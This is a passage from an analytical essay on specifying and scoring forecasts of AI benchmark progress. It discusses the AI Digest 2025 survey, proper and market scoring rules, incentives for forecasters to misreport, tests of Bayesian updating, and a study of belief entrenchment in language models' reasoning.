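The same benchmark name can refer to different sets of tasks. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the rules of the survey on 2025 that AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran with 421 participants. For Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking contests, the rules specified the tasks as first published in August 2024. The result came instead from a version rebuilt by Anthropic, which had only 39 of the tasks. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them, or 82%. Counting the missing task as a failure would have made the result 80%. OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, is harder to specify because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and about a tenth depend on live data from the web.

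The question must also specify the test set-up, including the harness, the treatment of cheating and the number of attempts. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Binksmith and colleagues accepted only scores from a single attempt at each problem, because a working programmer usually can't see the hidden tests that would show which of several attempts was right. They therefore excluded the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for its model o3, which they understood to be the best of five attempts. A model that solves a problem in 30% of its attempts has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of solving it at least once in five independent attempts.

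Scores also depend on who runs the test. The survey's organisers told forecasters that o3 had scored about 24% on FrontierMath, a figure from OpenAI's own evaluation. In Epoch AI's tests, o3's highest score was 18.7%. The organisers used Epoch AI's tests to resolve the question, so anyone who extrapolated from 24% started about five points too high.

A deadline can apply to a model's release, to the test or to the publication of the score. The result on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks the question named. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.2 would have done better if someone had tested them. The "best score" at a deadline therefore depends partly on which models have been tested by then. After publishing its review, Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%.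 This increased the error of the median forecast of 60% from 6.3 points to 12.6, and reduced the error of a 72% forecast from 5.7 points to 0.6. A question therefore needs a date after which corrections no longer count.

Finally, the organiser has to say what happens if the test disappears. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk ratings, the survey's organisers cancelled the question. Cancelling seems neutral, but it changes which answer is best. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 0.4 probability that a model would earn a high rating. She thinks the developer would drop the category with probability 0.5 if a high rating were coming and 0.2 if not. The question then survives and resolves "yes" with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and survives and resolves "no" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Only a surviving question affects her score, so her best report is

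0.20 / (0.20 + 0.48) = 0.29

and not 0.40. She would be reporting honestly, but on a conditional question that readers may not realise she has answered.

A question that covers all this might read:

> What is the highest score that ARC Prize will have published by the end of 31 December 2027 (UTC) for any model on the ARC-AGI-3 semi-private tasks with the Standard harness? Corrections count if ARC Prize publishes them by 31 January 2028. If ARC Prize changes the tasks or retires the harness before the deadline, the highest score published before the change counts.

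If a question fixes the harness, forecasters can ignore any gains from better harnesses, which a sponsor might care about a great deal. If the sponsor allows any harness, forecasters also have to predict how much engineering developers will do and what those developers will choose to publish. It's probably best to ask both questions separately.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Between 345 and 380 people answered each of the five benchmark questions. On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1. The other scores are percentages of tasks solved.

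| Benchmark | Starting score in the survey | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

The median forecasts were very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. They were much better than a forecast of no change, which would have missed the Cybench result by 47 points.

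Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that forecasters gave. On Cybench, many had expected developers to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny. The survey may also have held the forecasts down, because it gave 35% as the best score so far. Binksmith and colleagues later discovered that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

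Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, arguing that developers were optimising their models for the benchmark and that scores tend to rise quickly once they start climbing. The prediction in AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, was also too high. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the scenario had the score reaching 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

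Participants could also state an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average over the five benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained it, very close to the 80% target. But all the intervals for a benchmark are checked against the same result, so the table contains five tests of calibration, not several hundred. If the best Cybench score had been 65% instead of 82%, many more of the Cybench intervals would probably have contained it, even though the forecasters would have been no better at judging their uncertainty. Intervals did worse outside the benchmarks. Only 58% contained the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion against a median forecast of $16 billion.

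OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so participants who answered later had more evidence. The median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Ranking both groups together therefore partly rewards people for answering later. AI Futures Project reports that its own Daniel Kokotajlo ranked 41st of 413 on the full leaderboard, but 8th among the 138 who answered before o3 was announced.

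AI Futures Project gives the leaderboard's ranks but not its scoring formula. It says that Eli Lifland, one of the organisers, chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved, and that he kept his own place on the leaderboard anonymous for that reason. In its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, AI Digest told participants only that good scores might earn them a place on the leaderboard. According to Epoch AI, scores ran from about −6 to 2, and the averages for large groups were close to zero. A formula that compares each person with the other forecasters and heavily penalises confident mistakes could produce that pattern, but so could others. Without the formula, we can't check whether participants got the best expected score by answering honestly.

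The organisers repeated the survey for 2026 and closed it to entries on 25 January. Its questions cover the whole year, so they have not resolved yet.

### Forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings

The survey also asked whether OpenAI's rating of its models would rise by the end of 2025 for each of four kinds of risk. The possible ratings were low, medium, high and critical, and they describe models before OpenAI adds safeguards.

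| Risk | Rise in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Cancelled |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025. Two of its models had already reached the medium level for cybersecurity and autonomy, so those questions had resolved. The new system's category for biological and chemical capabilities differed slightly from the survey's, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that they would have to resolve that question as "ambiguous". However, Epoch AI's review of the final results lists it as a "yes".

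That one decision changes how good the forecasts look. If we treat each median as a single forecast, the average Brier loss over the three resolved questions is

(0.16 + 0.49 + 0.12) / 3 ≈ 0.26

which is slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get by always answering 50%. If the organisers had cancelled the chemical and biological question as planned, the average over the other two would have been 0.14.

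Epoch AI thinks forecasters missed this rise mainly because they underestimated how much models could help people without expertise create such threats. They may also have expected OpenAI to understate the risk. The questions were about what OpenAI would report, so forecasters had to predict the company's judgement and candour as well as the model's abilities.

### Longer forecasts and an expert panel

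In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasting, and others were experts in the subjects of the questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These included four on AI benchmarks and others on different measures of AI progress. Three of the benchmark questions were about language models' scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was about when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

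| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress. But the experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, so they would have earned a better logarithmic score on all four questions.

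Although the experts did better on the four AI benchmarks, they and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. The climate questions help to explain why. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. On both these questions and the AI benchmarks, experts expected faster technical progress than superforecasters did, which helped their scores on AI and hurt them on climate. With more AI questions, the same people could have ranked differently.

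Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which suits such formulas. The median of all forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts by about one standard deviation. It may have beaten the no-change formula, though the evidence is weak, and it did not beat the trend formula.

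The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing group of experts and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey of the panel from November and December 2025, which asked for forecasts of the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The 2026 question can now resolve only at 33% or higher, so the median forecast for 2026 was too low by at least 19 points.

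That miss is large, but it rests on very few problems. A reader commented under the Institute's post that the set had 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast of 14% corresponds to about two. A model that solves such problems 14% of the time would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. If ten models of that ability took the test and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would solve five or more is 39%. The real models' results are surely not independent, and GPT-5.2 was probably more capable than the experts had expected. Still, anyone forecasting the best score on a short test should go higher than the best model's ability alone would suggest, because the highest score usually includes some luck.

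### Scores relative to other forecasters

When people choose which questions to answer, as they could in the AI Digest survey, their average scores depend on those choices. One remedy is to compare each forecaster with others who answered the same question. Metaculus, a forecasting website, calls its version the peer score. Write p for the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. At any moment, her score is

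100 × (ln p − average of ln p for the other forecasters)

and Metaculus averages it over the time that the question is open. All the scores on a question add up to zero.

Suppose Anna gives the actual outcome of an easy question a probability of 0.85, and everybody else gives it 0.9. Ben gives the actual outcome of a hard question a probability of 0.2, and everybody else gives it 0.1. Anna's logarithmic score is much higher than Ben's (−0.16 against −1.61), but her peer score is lower (−6 against +69).

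The peer score depends on the outcome, so it is not a form of peer prediction, despite its name. Other forecasters' predictions only set its zero point. A forecaster who cannot influence those predictions maximises her expected peer score by maximising her expected logarithmic score, so she does best by reporting honestly, whether or not the forecasters share a prior.

But peer scores give forecasters a reason to withhold useful evidence, because each forecaster gains when others do badly. A forecaster can also get a good relative score with a poor forecast. Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey, although by her own account she was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and forecast revenue of $17 billion when the answer was about $30.5 billion. Most of the others also underestimated revenue.

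Another method estimates how difficult each question was and corrects for it. ForecastBench, a test of how well AI models forecast real events, does this because it keeps adding new questions and models. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and others from public databases, as Epoch AI explains. A standard way to estimate difficulty is to treat each loss as the sum of two parts, one for the forecaster and one for the question. For example:

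| Brier loss | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.05 | 0.20 | no answer | 0.125 |
| Ben | no answer | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.230 |

Anna's average is better, but on the only question they share, Ben's loss is lower by 0.04. The adjustment assumes that he would have had the same advantage on the others, so it attributes the rest of the difference to question 1 being easy and question 3 being hard, and ranks Ben first. With only one shared question, this ranking is unreliable. It becomes more reliable when many forecasters answer overlapping sets of questions, but it would still be misleading if Ben were good at one subject and poor at another.

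In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier loss of 0.081, and the best AI model at the time, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The Institute waits 50 days before ranking a new model because it found that a reliable estimate requires about that many days of forecasts.

ForecastBench now converts these losses into a Brier Index, where 100% is perfect, 50% is an uninformed guess and 0% is as wrong as possible. The formula 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier loss, fits this description and would turn 0.081 and 0.101 into about 72% and 68%. The conversion doesn't change the ranking, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* notes that it slightly changes the projected date when AI models catch up with superforecasters, because a straight trend on one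 scale is a curve on the other.

A sponsor should not use an index of this form to pay for single forecasts. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a probability of q, her Brier loss is (1 − q)², so the formula gives her a score of 100q. This is the improper score under which Anna did best by claiming to be certain.

### Benchmarks that rise together

Epoch AI found that models' scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are strongly correlated with their scores on the other three benchmarks in the survey, perhaps because all five reflect the same underlying capability. Binksmith and colleagues found that people's forecasts for most of the survey's questions were also positively correlated.

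In her forecasts for 2026, Cotra predicted a value of 169 for Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combined 37 benchmarks at the time. She then used the scores implied by that value as her forecasts for the hardest tier of FrontierMath and for every other benchmark in the index where scores were far from the maximum. If her forecast of the index is wrong, scoring these benchmarks separately would mostly count the same error many times.

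To see what this does to a contest, suppose that Anna always expects fast progress and Ben always expects slow progress, and that half of all years are fast. In a fast year Anna beats Ben on each benchmark with probability 0.8, and in a slow year with probability 0.2. Given the kind of year, the benchmarks are independent. In the long run, each of them wins half the time. But in a single year with five benchmarks, the chance that one of them wins all five is

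0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ = 0.33

Two equally good forecasters will produce a clean sweep in one year out of three on average, so a sweep is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. If the benchmarks were independent coin tosses, the probability of a sweep in a given year would be 0.06.

In this example, the outcomes of any two benchmarks in the same year have a correlation of 0.36. By the earlier formula for correlated questions, five benchmarks are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.36), or about two independent ones, and a hundred would be equivalent to fewer than three. The same discount applies to the experts' lead on the tournament's four AI benchmarks, because all four depended on how quickly language models improved after 2022.

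### Short and long timelines

Half of the AI Digest forecasters had short timelines, meaning they expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their scores with those of the forecasters who expected this later. On the five benchmarks, the short-timeline group averaged −0.014 and the other group averaged +0.059, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.39).

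The test does not show that the two views of the future are equally accurate. Hundreds of people took part, but they all forecast the same five results from the same year. If models had improved faster in 2025, the people with short timelines would probably have scored better as a group, since they tended to forecast higher results. The test treats each person's score as independent evidence, so it does not account for this shared luck.

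How much we can learn from a result also depends on how differently the two groups forecast it. Suppose that people with short timelines gave a FrontierMath score near 40% a probability of 0.25, and people with long timelines gave it 0.30. After a score near 40%, someone who had thought both views equally likely should lower her probability for short timelines only from 50% to 0.25 / 0.55, or about 45%. A score near 80% might have moved her much further if the groups had disagreed more about how likely it was.

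The groups may not disagree about benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still have long timelines, because she thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close machines are to replacing workers. Benchmark scores alone would not settle this disagreement, which Epoch AI describes as a crucial difference between Lifland, whose timelines are short, and Ege Erdil, who expects AI to take several decades.

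AI Futures Project observes that the median forecaster was about right on benchmarks and expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Forecasters who gave later dates did just as well on the benchmarks, so the reasoning that suggests AI is on track for 2030, which AI Futures Project calls naive, would support the later dates too. Participants' accuracy on short-run questions in the 2022 tournament also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, which is a further reason for caution.

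A survey could test the disagreement more directly by asking what high benchmark scores will lead to. For example, it could ask people to forecast what AI companies' revenue would be, or what share of a firm's software work models would do without help, if the best OSWorld score passed 90%. Lifland and Erdil might agree about the score and still give very different answers.

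## Scoring the change in a forecast when evidence arrives

In the AI Digest survey, people who answered after OpenAI announced o3 forecast the FrontierMath result more accurately than people who had answered before. These were different people, so the comparison doesn't show how much any one of them learned from the announcement. To measure that, a sponsor can ask the same person for a forecast before and after the evidence arrives, and score both when the result comes out.

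Suppose Anna gives a probability of 0.30 that a new model will pass a threshold on a benchmark. The developer then releases an early test score, and she moves to 0.60. Her logarithmic score changes by

ln(0.60 / 0.30) = +0.69 if the model passes

ln(0.40 / 0.70) = −0.56 if it fails

She now believes the probability is 0.60, so she expects her score to change by 0.6 × 0.69 − 0.4 × 0.56 = +0.19. She would expect to lose the same amount by still reporting 0.30, which she no longer believes. Anyone who changes her mind therefore expects her new forecast to score better than her old one, whether or not she has learned anything.

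### Why paying for improvement backfires

If the sponsor pays Anna only for the change in her score, she wants her first score to be as bad as possible.

Suppose she expects a good early score with probability 0.7 if the model will pass and 0.2 if it will not. Before the test, she gives a good early score a probability of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35. Her forecast would rise to 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.60 after a good score and fall to 0.09 / 0.65 = 0.14 after a poor one. If she is honest both times, she expects her log score to improve by 0.11. If she opens with 0.99 instead of her honest 0.30 and is honest afterwards, she expects an improvement of 2.73, and she can raise this without limit by opening closer to 1. The quadratic score limits the gain, but opening with 1 would still add 0.7² = 0.49 to an honest expected improvement of about 0.05.

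Ranking people by improvement is misleading even if everybody is honest. If Ben had said 0.60 from the start and stayed there, his improvement would be zero. Yet his final forecast would be as good as Anna's, and if the model passes, his first forecast would have been better than hers.

One fix is to pay Anna the sum of her two scores. Each report then affects only its own score, so she does best by being honest both times. Reporting 0.99 first would lower her expected total score by 2.62. The sponsor can pay more for one forecast than the other, as long as both weights are positive. Paying for improvement breaks this condition because it gives the first forecast a weight of −1. The sponsor can still calculate the improvement afterwards to see how much the evidence improved the forecast, provided that nobody's pay or rank depends on it.

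The other repair still pays for improvement but measures it against someone else's forecast, such as the sponsor's. Anna then receives her score minus the sponsor's. She can't affect the sponsor's score, so honesty is again her best choice. If the sponsor's forecast is 0.30, she can also guarantee herself a payment of zero by repeating it.

Neither repair requires the sponsor to know Anna's prior.

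### Hanson's market scoring rule

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, uses each forecaster's report as the starting point for the next. The sponsor publishes an opening forecast, and anyone may replace the current forecast with a new one. If outcome i occurs, whoever replaced the forecast r with r′ receives

sᵢ(r′) − sᵢ(r)

where sᵢ is a proper score for outcome i. With the logarithmic score, this is b ln(r′ᵢ / rᵢ), where rᵢ and r′ᵢ are the old and new probabilities of outcome i and b sets the size of the stakes. For example, with b = 1 and an opening forecast of 0.30:

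| Forecaster | Moves the forecast | Payment if the model passes | Payment if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.30 to 0.60 | +0.69 | −0.56 |
| Ben | 0.60 to 0.45 | −0.29 | +0.32 |
| Carla | 0.45 to 0.80 | +0.58 | −1.01 |
| All three | 0.30 to 0.80 | +0.98 | −1.25 |

The scores of the forecasts in between cancel, so the sponsor's total cost depends only on the opening and final forecasts. If a hundred more forecasters took part and the final forecast was still 0.80, the sponsor would pay the same. With n outcomes that start out equally likely, the sponsor can lose at most b ln n, as Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009) note in *Gaming Prediction Markets*. For a yes-or-no question with b = $100, this is $69. Hanson advises a sponsor who wants to keep the expected cost low to open at her own belief.

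In an ordinary betting market, Anna can trade only if somebody takes the other side. Rational, risk-neutral people who share a prior with her might never do so, because her offer to bet is a sign that she knows something they don't. A market scoring rule gives even a single forecaster a reason to take part, which makes it attractive for AI evaluations that only a few people know much about.

The logarithmic version also suits people who know about only one part of a question. Suppose the market covers both whether the model will pass and whether its developer will release it before July. Anna may have a view on how likely the model is to pass if it is released before July, but not on when it will be released. She can bet on that conditional probability without changing the market's probability of a release before July. Hanson proves that only the logarithmic rule allows this when there are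 three or more outcomes.

A forecaster who trades once needs no common prior, since her best report is what she believes. But without a common prior, the final forecast may be hard to interpret. Suppose Anna thinks the model has a 0.60 chance of passing, Ben thinks it has a 0.45 chance, and neither learns from the other. They could take turns moving the forecast between the two numbers, each expecting a profit every time. Each time Anna moves it back up, she stands to gain another 0.29 if the model passes and lose another 0.32 if it fails. Hanson expects people to stop when they don't want to take on more risk. The final forecast would then depend partly on who was willing to risk more money.

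### When one person trades twice

Anna may also want to hide what she knows if she can trade again later. Suppose a model passes an evaluation only if it passes both parts, and outsiders give it an independent 50% chance of passing each part, so the market opens at 0.25. Anna has seen the result of the first part and Ben the result of the second. Anna trades first, then Ben, then Anna again.

Suppose the model passed the first part. If Anna honestly moves the forecast to 0.50, her expected score is 0.5 ln(0.50 / 0.25) + 0.5 ln(0.50 / 0.75) = 0.14. Ben can then work out the outcome, so he moves the forecast to 0 or 1 and leaves her nothing more to earn. If she waits instead, and Ben thinks this means she knows nothing, he moves the forecast to 0.50 if the model passed the second part and to 0 if it failed. When he moves it to 0.50, which happens half the time, Anna moves it to 1 and earns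 0.69, so waiting is worth 0.35 to her. If the model failed the first part, waiting is also worth 0.35, while honestly moving the forecast to 0 earns her 0.29.

She might do even better by lying. If the model fails the first part, she could move the forecast to 0.50 as if it had passed. This lowers her score by 0.41. But if Ben then sees that the model passed the second part and moves the forecast to 0.99, she gains 4.6 by lowering it to 0.

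Chen and colleagues prove that trading honestly at once is not an equilibrium under the logarithmic rule when the traders' signals are independent before anyone knows the outcome, as in this example. When the signals are instead independent given the outcome, trading honestly at once is the only equilibrium, because the traders' evidence partly overlaps and whoever trades first earns more from it. Two early tests of the same model might give such signals if their errors were unrelated.

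However, Chen and colleagues' guarantee for repeated trading assumes that all traders know and agree on the joint probabilities of the signals and the outcome, which means they share a prior. The market scoring rule needs no shared prior if each person trades only once. The choice of score also matters. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) shows that if the signals follow a joint normal distribution, being honest early is never a trader's best response under the quadratic rule, however the signals are correlated.

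Ban also shows that a person who trades both before and after someone else does best by making the first report that leaves the other trader the smallest expected reward. He compares three ways to remove this incentive:

- **Pay everyone the score of the final forecast.** Nobody gains by misleading the others, but people have no reason to hurry, and those who know nothing earn as much as those who know a lot.
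- **Pay each person the lowest of her payments.** She will then trade only once, so the sponsor won't hear what she learns later.
- **Reduce scores over time.** The sponsor multiplies each forecast's score by a factor that gets smaller the later the forecast arrives. Under fairly mild conditions, a steep enough reduction makes immediate honesty best, unless the signals are perfectly correlated.

Ban prefers the last option. But how steep the reduction must be depends on how the traders' signals are related, which a sponsor who is unfamiliar with the forecasters may not know.

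### Tests of updating that need no outcome

A sponsor can check some things before the result arrives. If Anna expected to believe 0.40 next week, she should already believe more than 0.30 today. A Bayesian's expected next forecast equals her present one, which statisticians call the martingale property. In the benchmark example, Anna expects

0.35 × 0.60 + 0.65 × 0.138 = 0.30

Individual forecasts can move a lot, but nobody should be able to predict the direction from the forecaster's present belief.

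Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a second test from this. They measure movement by the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, and the uncertainty of a forecast π by π(1 − π). For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. The proof takes one line. If a forecast moves from π to π′, movement minus uncertainty reduction is

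(π′ − π)² − [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)] = (2π − 1)(π − π′)

and the right-hand side averages zero because π′ averages π.

If we follow Anna's forecast until the result is known, there are four possible paths:

| Early score and result | Probability | Forecasts | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, passes | 0.21 | 0.30 → 0.60 → 1 | 0.25 |
| Good, fails | 0.14 | 0.30 → 0.60 → 0 | 0.45 |
| Poor, passes | 0.09 | 0.30 → 0.14 → 1 | 0.77 |
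| Poor, fails | 0.56 | 0.30 → 0.14 → 0 | 0.05 |

The average movement is 0.21, which equals her initial uncertainty of 0.3 × 0.7. It would still be 0.21 if she saw fifty early scores, or none, instead of one.

Someone who keeps changing her mind without becoming more certain is probably not updating correctly. Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.5 and then swings between 0.3 and 0.7 with each week's AI news. Each full swing adds 0.16 (the square of 0.4) to her movement. Augenblick and Rabin show that a Bayesian who starts at 0.5 has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.07, which she would exceed after thirteen swings.

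The test assumes that the starting belief matches the real frequency of the event. Suppose Anna starts at 0.30 on many such questions, is right about how the early test behaves, and applies Bayes' rule perfectly, but 70% of the models pass. Her average forecast would rise from 0.30 to 0.39 after the early test, and her average movement until the result would be 0.32 instead of 0.21. If only 10% of the models passed, her average movement would be 0.15. She would fail the test in both cases because of her starting belief, although she updated correctly. A sponsor who asked her in advance how far a good early score would move her could begin to distinguish a wrong starting belief from a mistake in updating.

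The same difficulty affects the evidence about people. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than three thousand forecasters who followed nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, movement in the forecasts exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by 20%. The forecasters may have overreacted to news or given too little weight to what they already believed, but overconfident starting forecasts would also produce excess movement. Augenblick and Rabin also found that people whose forecasts moved a lot on one event tended to show the same pattern on others, and that rounding and ordinary reporting errors are too small to explain the excess.

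A forecaster can also pass a test based on averages by making opposite mistakes. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) report in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If people forecasting AI do the same, they will move too much on minor benchmark news and too little on a decisive evaluation. These errors may cancel, so it would be better to test responses to weak and strong evidence separately.

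To test whether a forecaster revises her benchmark forecasts too much, a sponsor needs her distribution, or at least her standard deviation, as well as her expected score. If she raises her expected score from 40 to 55, the squared change is 225, but we can't tell whether this is too much without knowing how unsure she was. Augenblick and Rabin show that the expected squared change should equal the expected fall in variance. If she started with a standard deviation of 20, a typical change of 15 points should reduce it to about 13, since the variance falls from 400 to 400 − 225 = 175.

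### The Martingale Score for language models

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use the martingale property to test how language models reason. They compare the probability that a model's text expresses before and after some reasoning, and fit the line

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

across many questions. The slope M is the Martingale Score. A Bayesian whose starting beliefs match the real frequencies would have an expected slope of zero. A positive slope means that beliefs which start high tend to rise relative to beliefs which start low. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment.

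The experiments covered six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. The questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket, from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and from paper acceptance decisions at a machine learning conference. The models either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of themselves, with no special instructions, with instructions to think critically, or with instructions to argue only for their existing belief.

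With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject had a positive score.

| Subject | Average score, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 |
| Conference papers | 0.086 |
| Reddit debates | 0.103 |

These scores are for a single reasoning step. On forecasting questions, the gap between a belief that starts at 0.8 and one that starts at 0.3 would widen by about two percentage points per step, and this could add up over a long argument. Telling models to think critically made little difference on average (0.072, against 0.075 without instructions). In debates on forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

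He and colleagues also found that, on forecasting questions, combinations with a Martingale Score further from zero tended to be less accurate, as measured by Brier loss. With step-by-step reasoning, the loss was slightly better than that of always answering 50% when the score was zero, and worse when the score was 0.04. They did not find this relationship for conference papers, which they attribute to noise in the acceptance decisions.

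The models may not have been giving too much weight to their initial opinions, because a model that starts too cautiously and then reasons well will also get a positive score. For example, if it starts by giving 0.6 to events that happen 80% of the time and 0.4 to events that happen 20% of the time, good reasoning will move its forecasts away from 0.5. The link between the score and worse accuracy counts against this explanation for forecasting questions, but it comes from comparing different combinations of models and instructions, which may differ in other ways.

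Another weakness is how belief was measured. GPT-4o read each piece of reasoning and was instructed to give its own probabilities as an independent observer, so the score may partly measure how persuasive one-sided arguments were to GPT-4o. Other language models and two human readers gave similar probabilities, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88, but they had the same task, so their agreement doesn't rule out that possibility.

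The study also tested only reasoning, without a search for new evidence, so its results don't show how a model would revise a forecast after an early benchmark score. All six models it tested are now old.

### Why coherent updating is not accuracy

A forecaster can pass every one of these tests by ignoring the evidence. If 30% of models reach a threshold, someone who assigns each one a probability of 0.30 and never updates is coherent. Her Brier loss is 0.21, while Anna, who uses the early scores, has an expected loss of 0.16.

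Someone who reads the evidence backwards can also pass a test that uses only forecasts. Suppose that half of all models pass an evaluation and that an early test predicts the result correctly 80% of the time. Anna moves from 0.5 to 0.8 after a good early score and to 0.2 after a poor one. Dan has mixed up the labels and does the reverse. Both have an average forecast of 0.5 after the early test and a movement of 0.3² = 0.09, which matches the fall in uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.16. No test that uses only their forecasts can distinguish them, yet Anna's Brier loss is 0.16 and Dan's is 0.52, about twice what he would get by always saying 0.5.

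Published results would soon expose Dan. If no result will be published, the scorer needs something else to compare his before-and-after reports with, such as another person's report.

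## Whether forecasters differ in their evidence or in their priors

What a scorer can learn by comparing two people's reports depends on why the reports differ. In the App Store example, Anna and Ben still disagreed after sharing their verdicts because their priors differed. Real forecasters can rarely list all their evidence as Anna and Ben did, so it is hard to tell whether two people disagree because they have seen different evidence or because they have different priors.

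### Why people with a common prior can't agree to disagree

The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1960s that two people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) treats this view as equivalent to assuming a common prior. He proves that if two people share a prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal.

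Suppose a developer has built four versions of a model, numbered 1 to 4, and picks one at random for release. Versions 1 and 4 would pass a certain evaluation, and versions 2 and 3 would fail. Anna finds out whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Ben finds out only whether it is version 4. Each knows what kind of fact the other has learned, but not the answer. (This is Aumann's own example with a story added.)

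The developer picks version 1. Anna knows that the version is 1 or 2, so she puts the probability of a pass at 1/2. Ben knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so he puts it at 1/3.

Anna and Ben can work out each other's forecasts without speaking. Anna knows that Ben has ruled out version 4, so his forecast must be 1/3. Ben knows that Anna's forecast is 1/2, because one version in each of her pairs passes. So two people with a common prior can know each other's forecasts and still disagree.

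But their forecasts are not yet common knowledge, which means that both people know something, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. As far as Ben can tell, the model might be version 3. Anna would then have learned that the number was high, and she wouldn't know whether Ben was at 1/3 or at 1. If they announce their forecasts in turn, this uncertainty disappears:

| Announcement | What the listener learns |
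|---|---|
| Anna: 1/2 | Nothing, since she would have said this in any case |
| Ben: 1/3 | It is not version 4, or he would have said 1 |
| Anna: 1/2 again | It is not version 3, or she would now have said 0 |
| Ben: 1/2 | They agree |

Ben changes his mind because Anna doesn't change hers. Neither of them ever says what she or he had found out.

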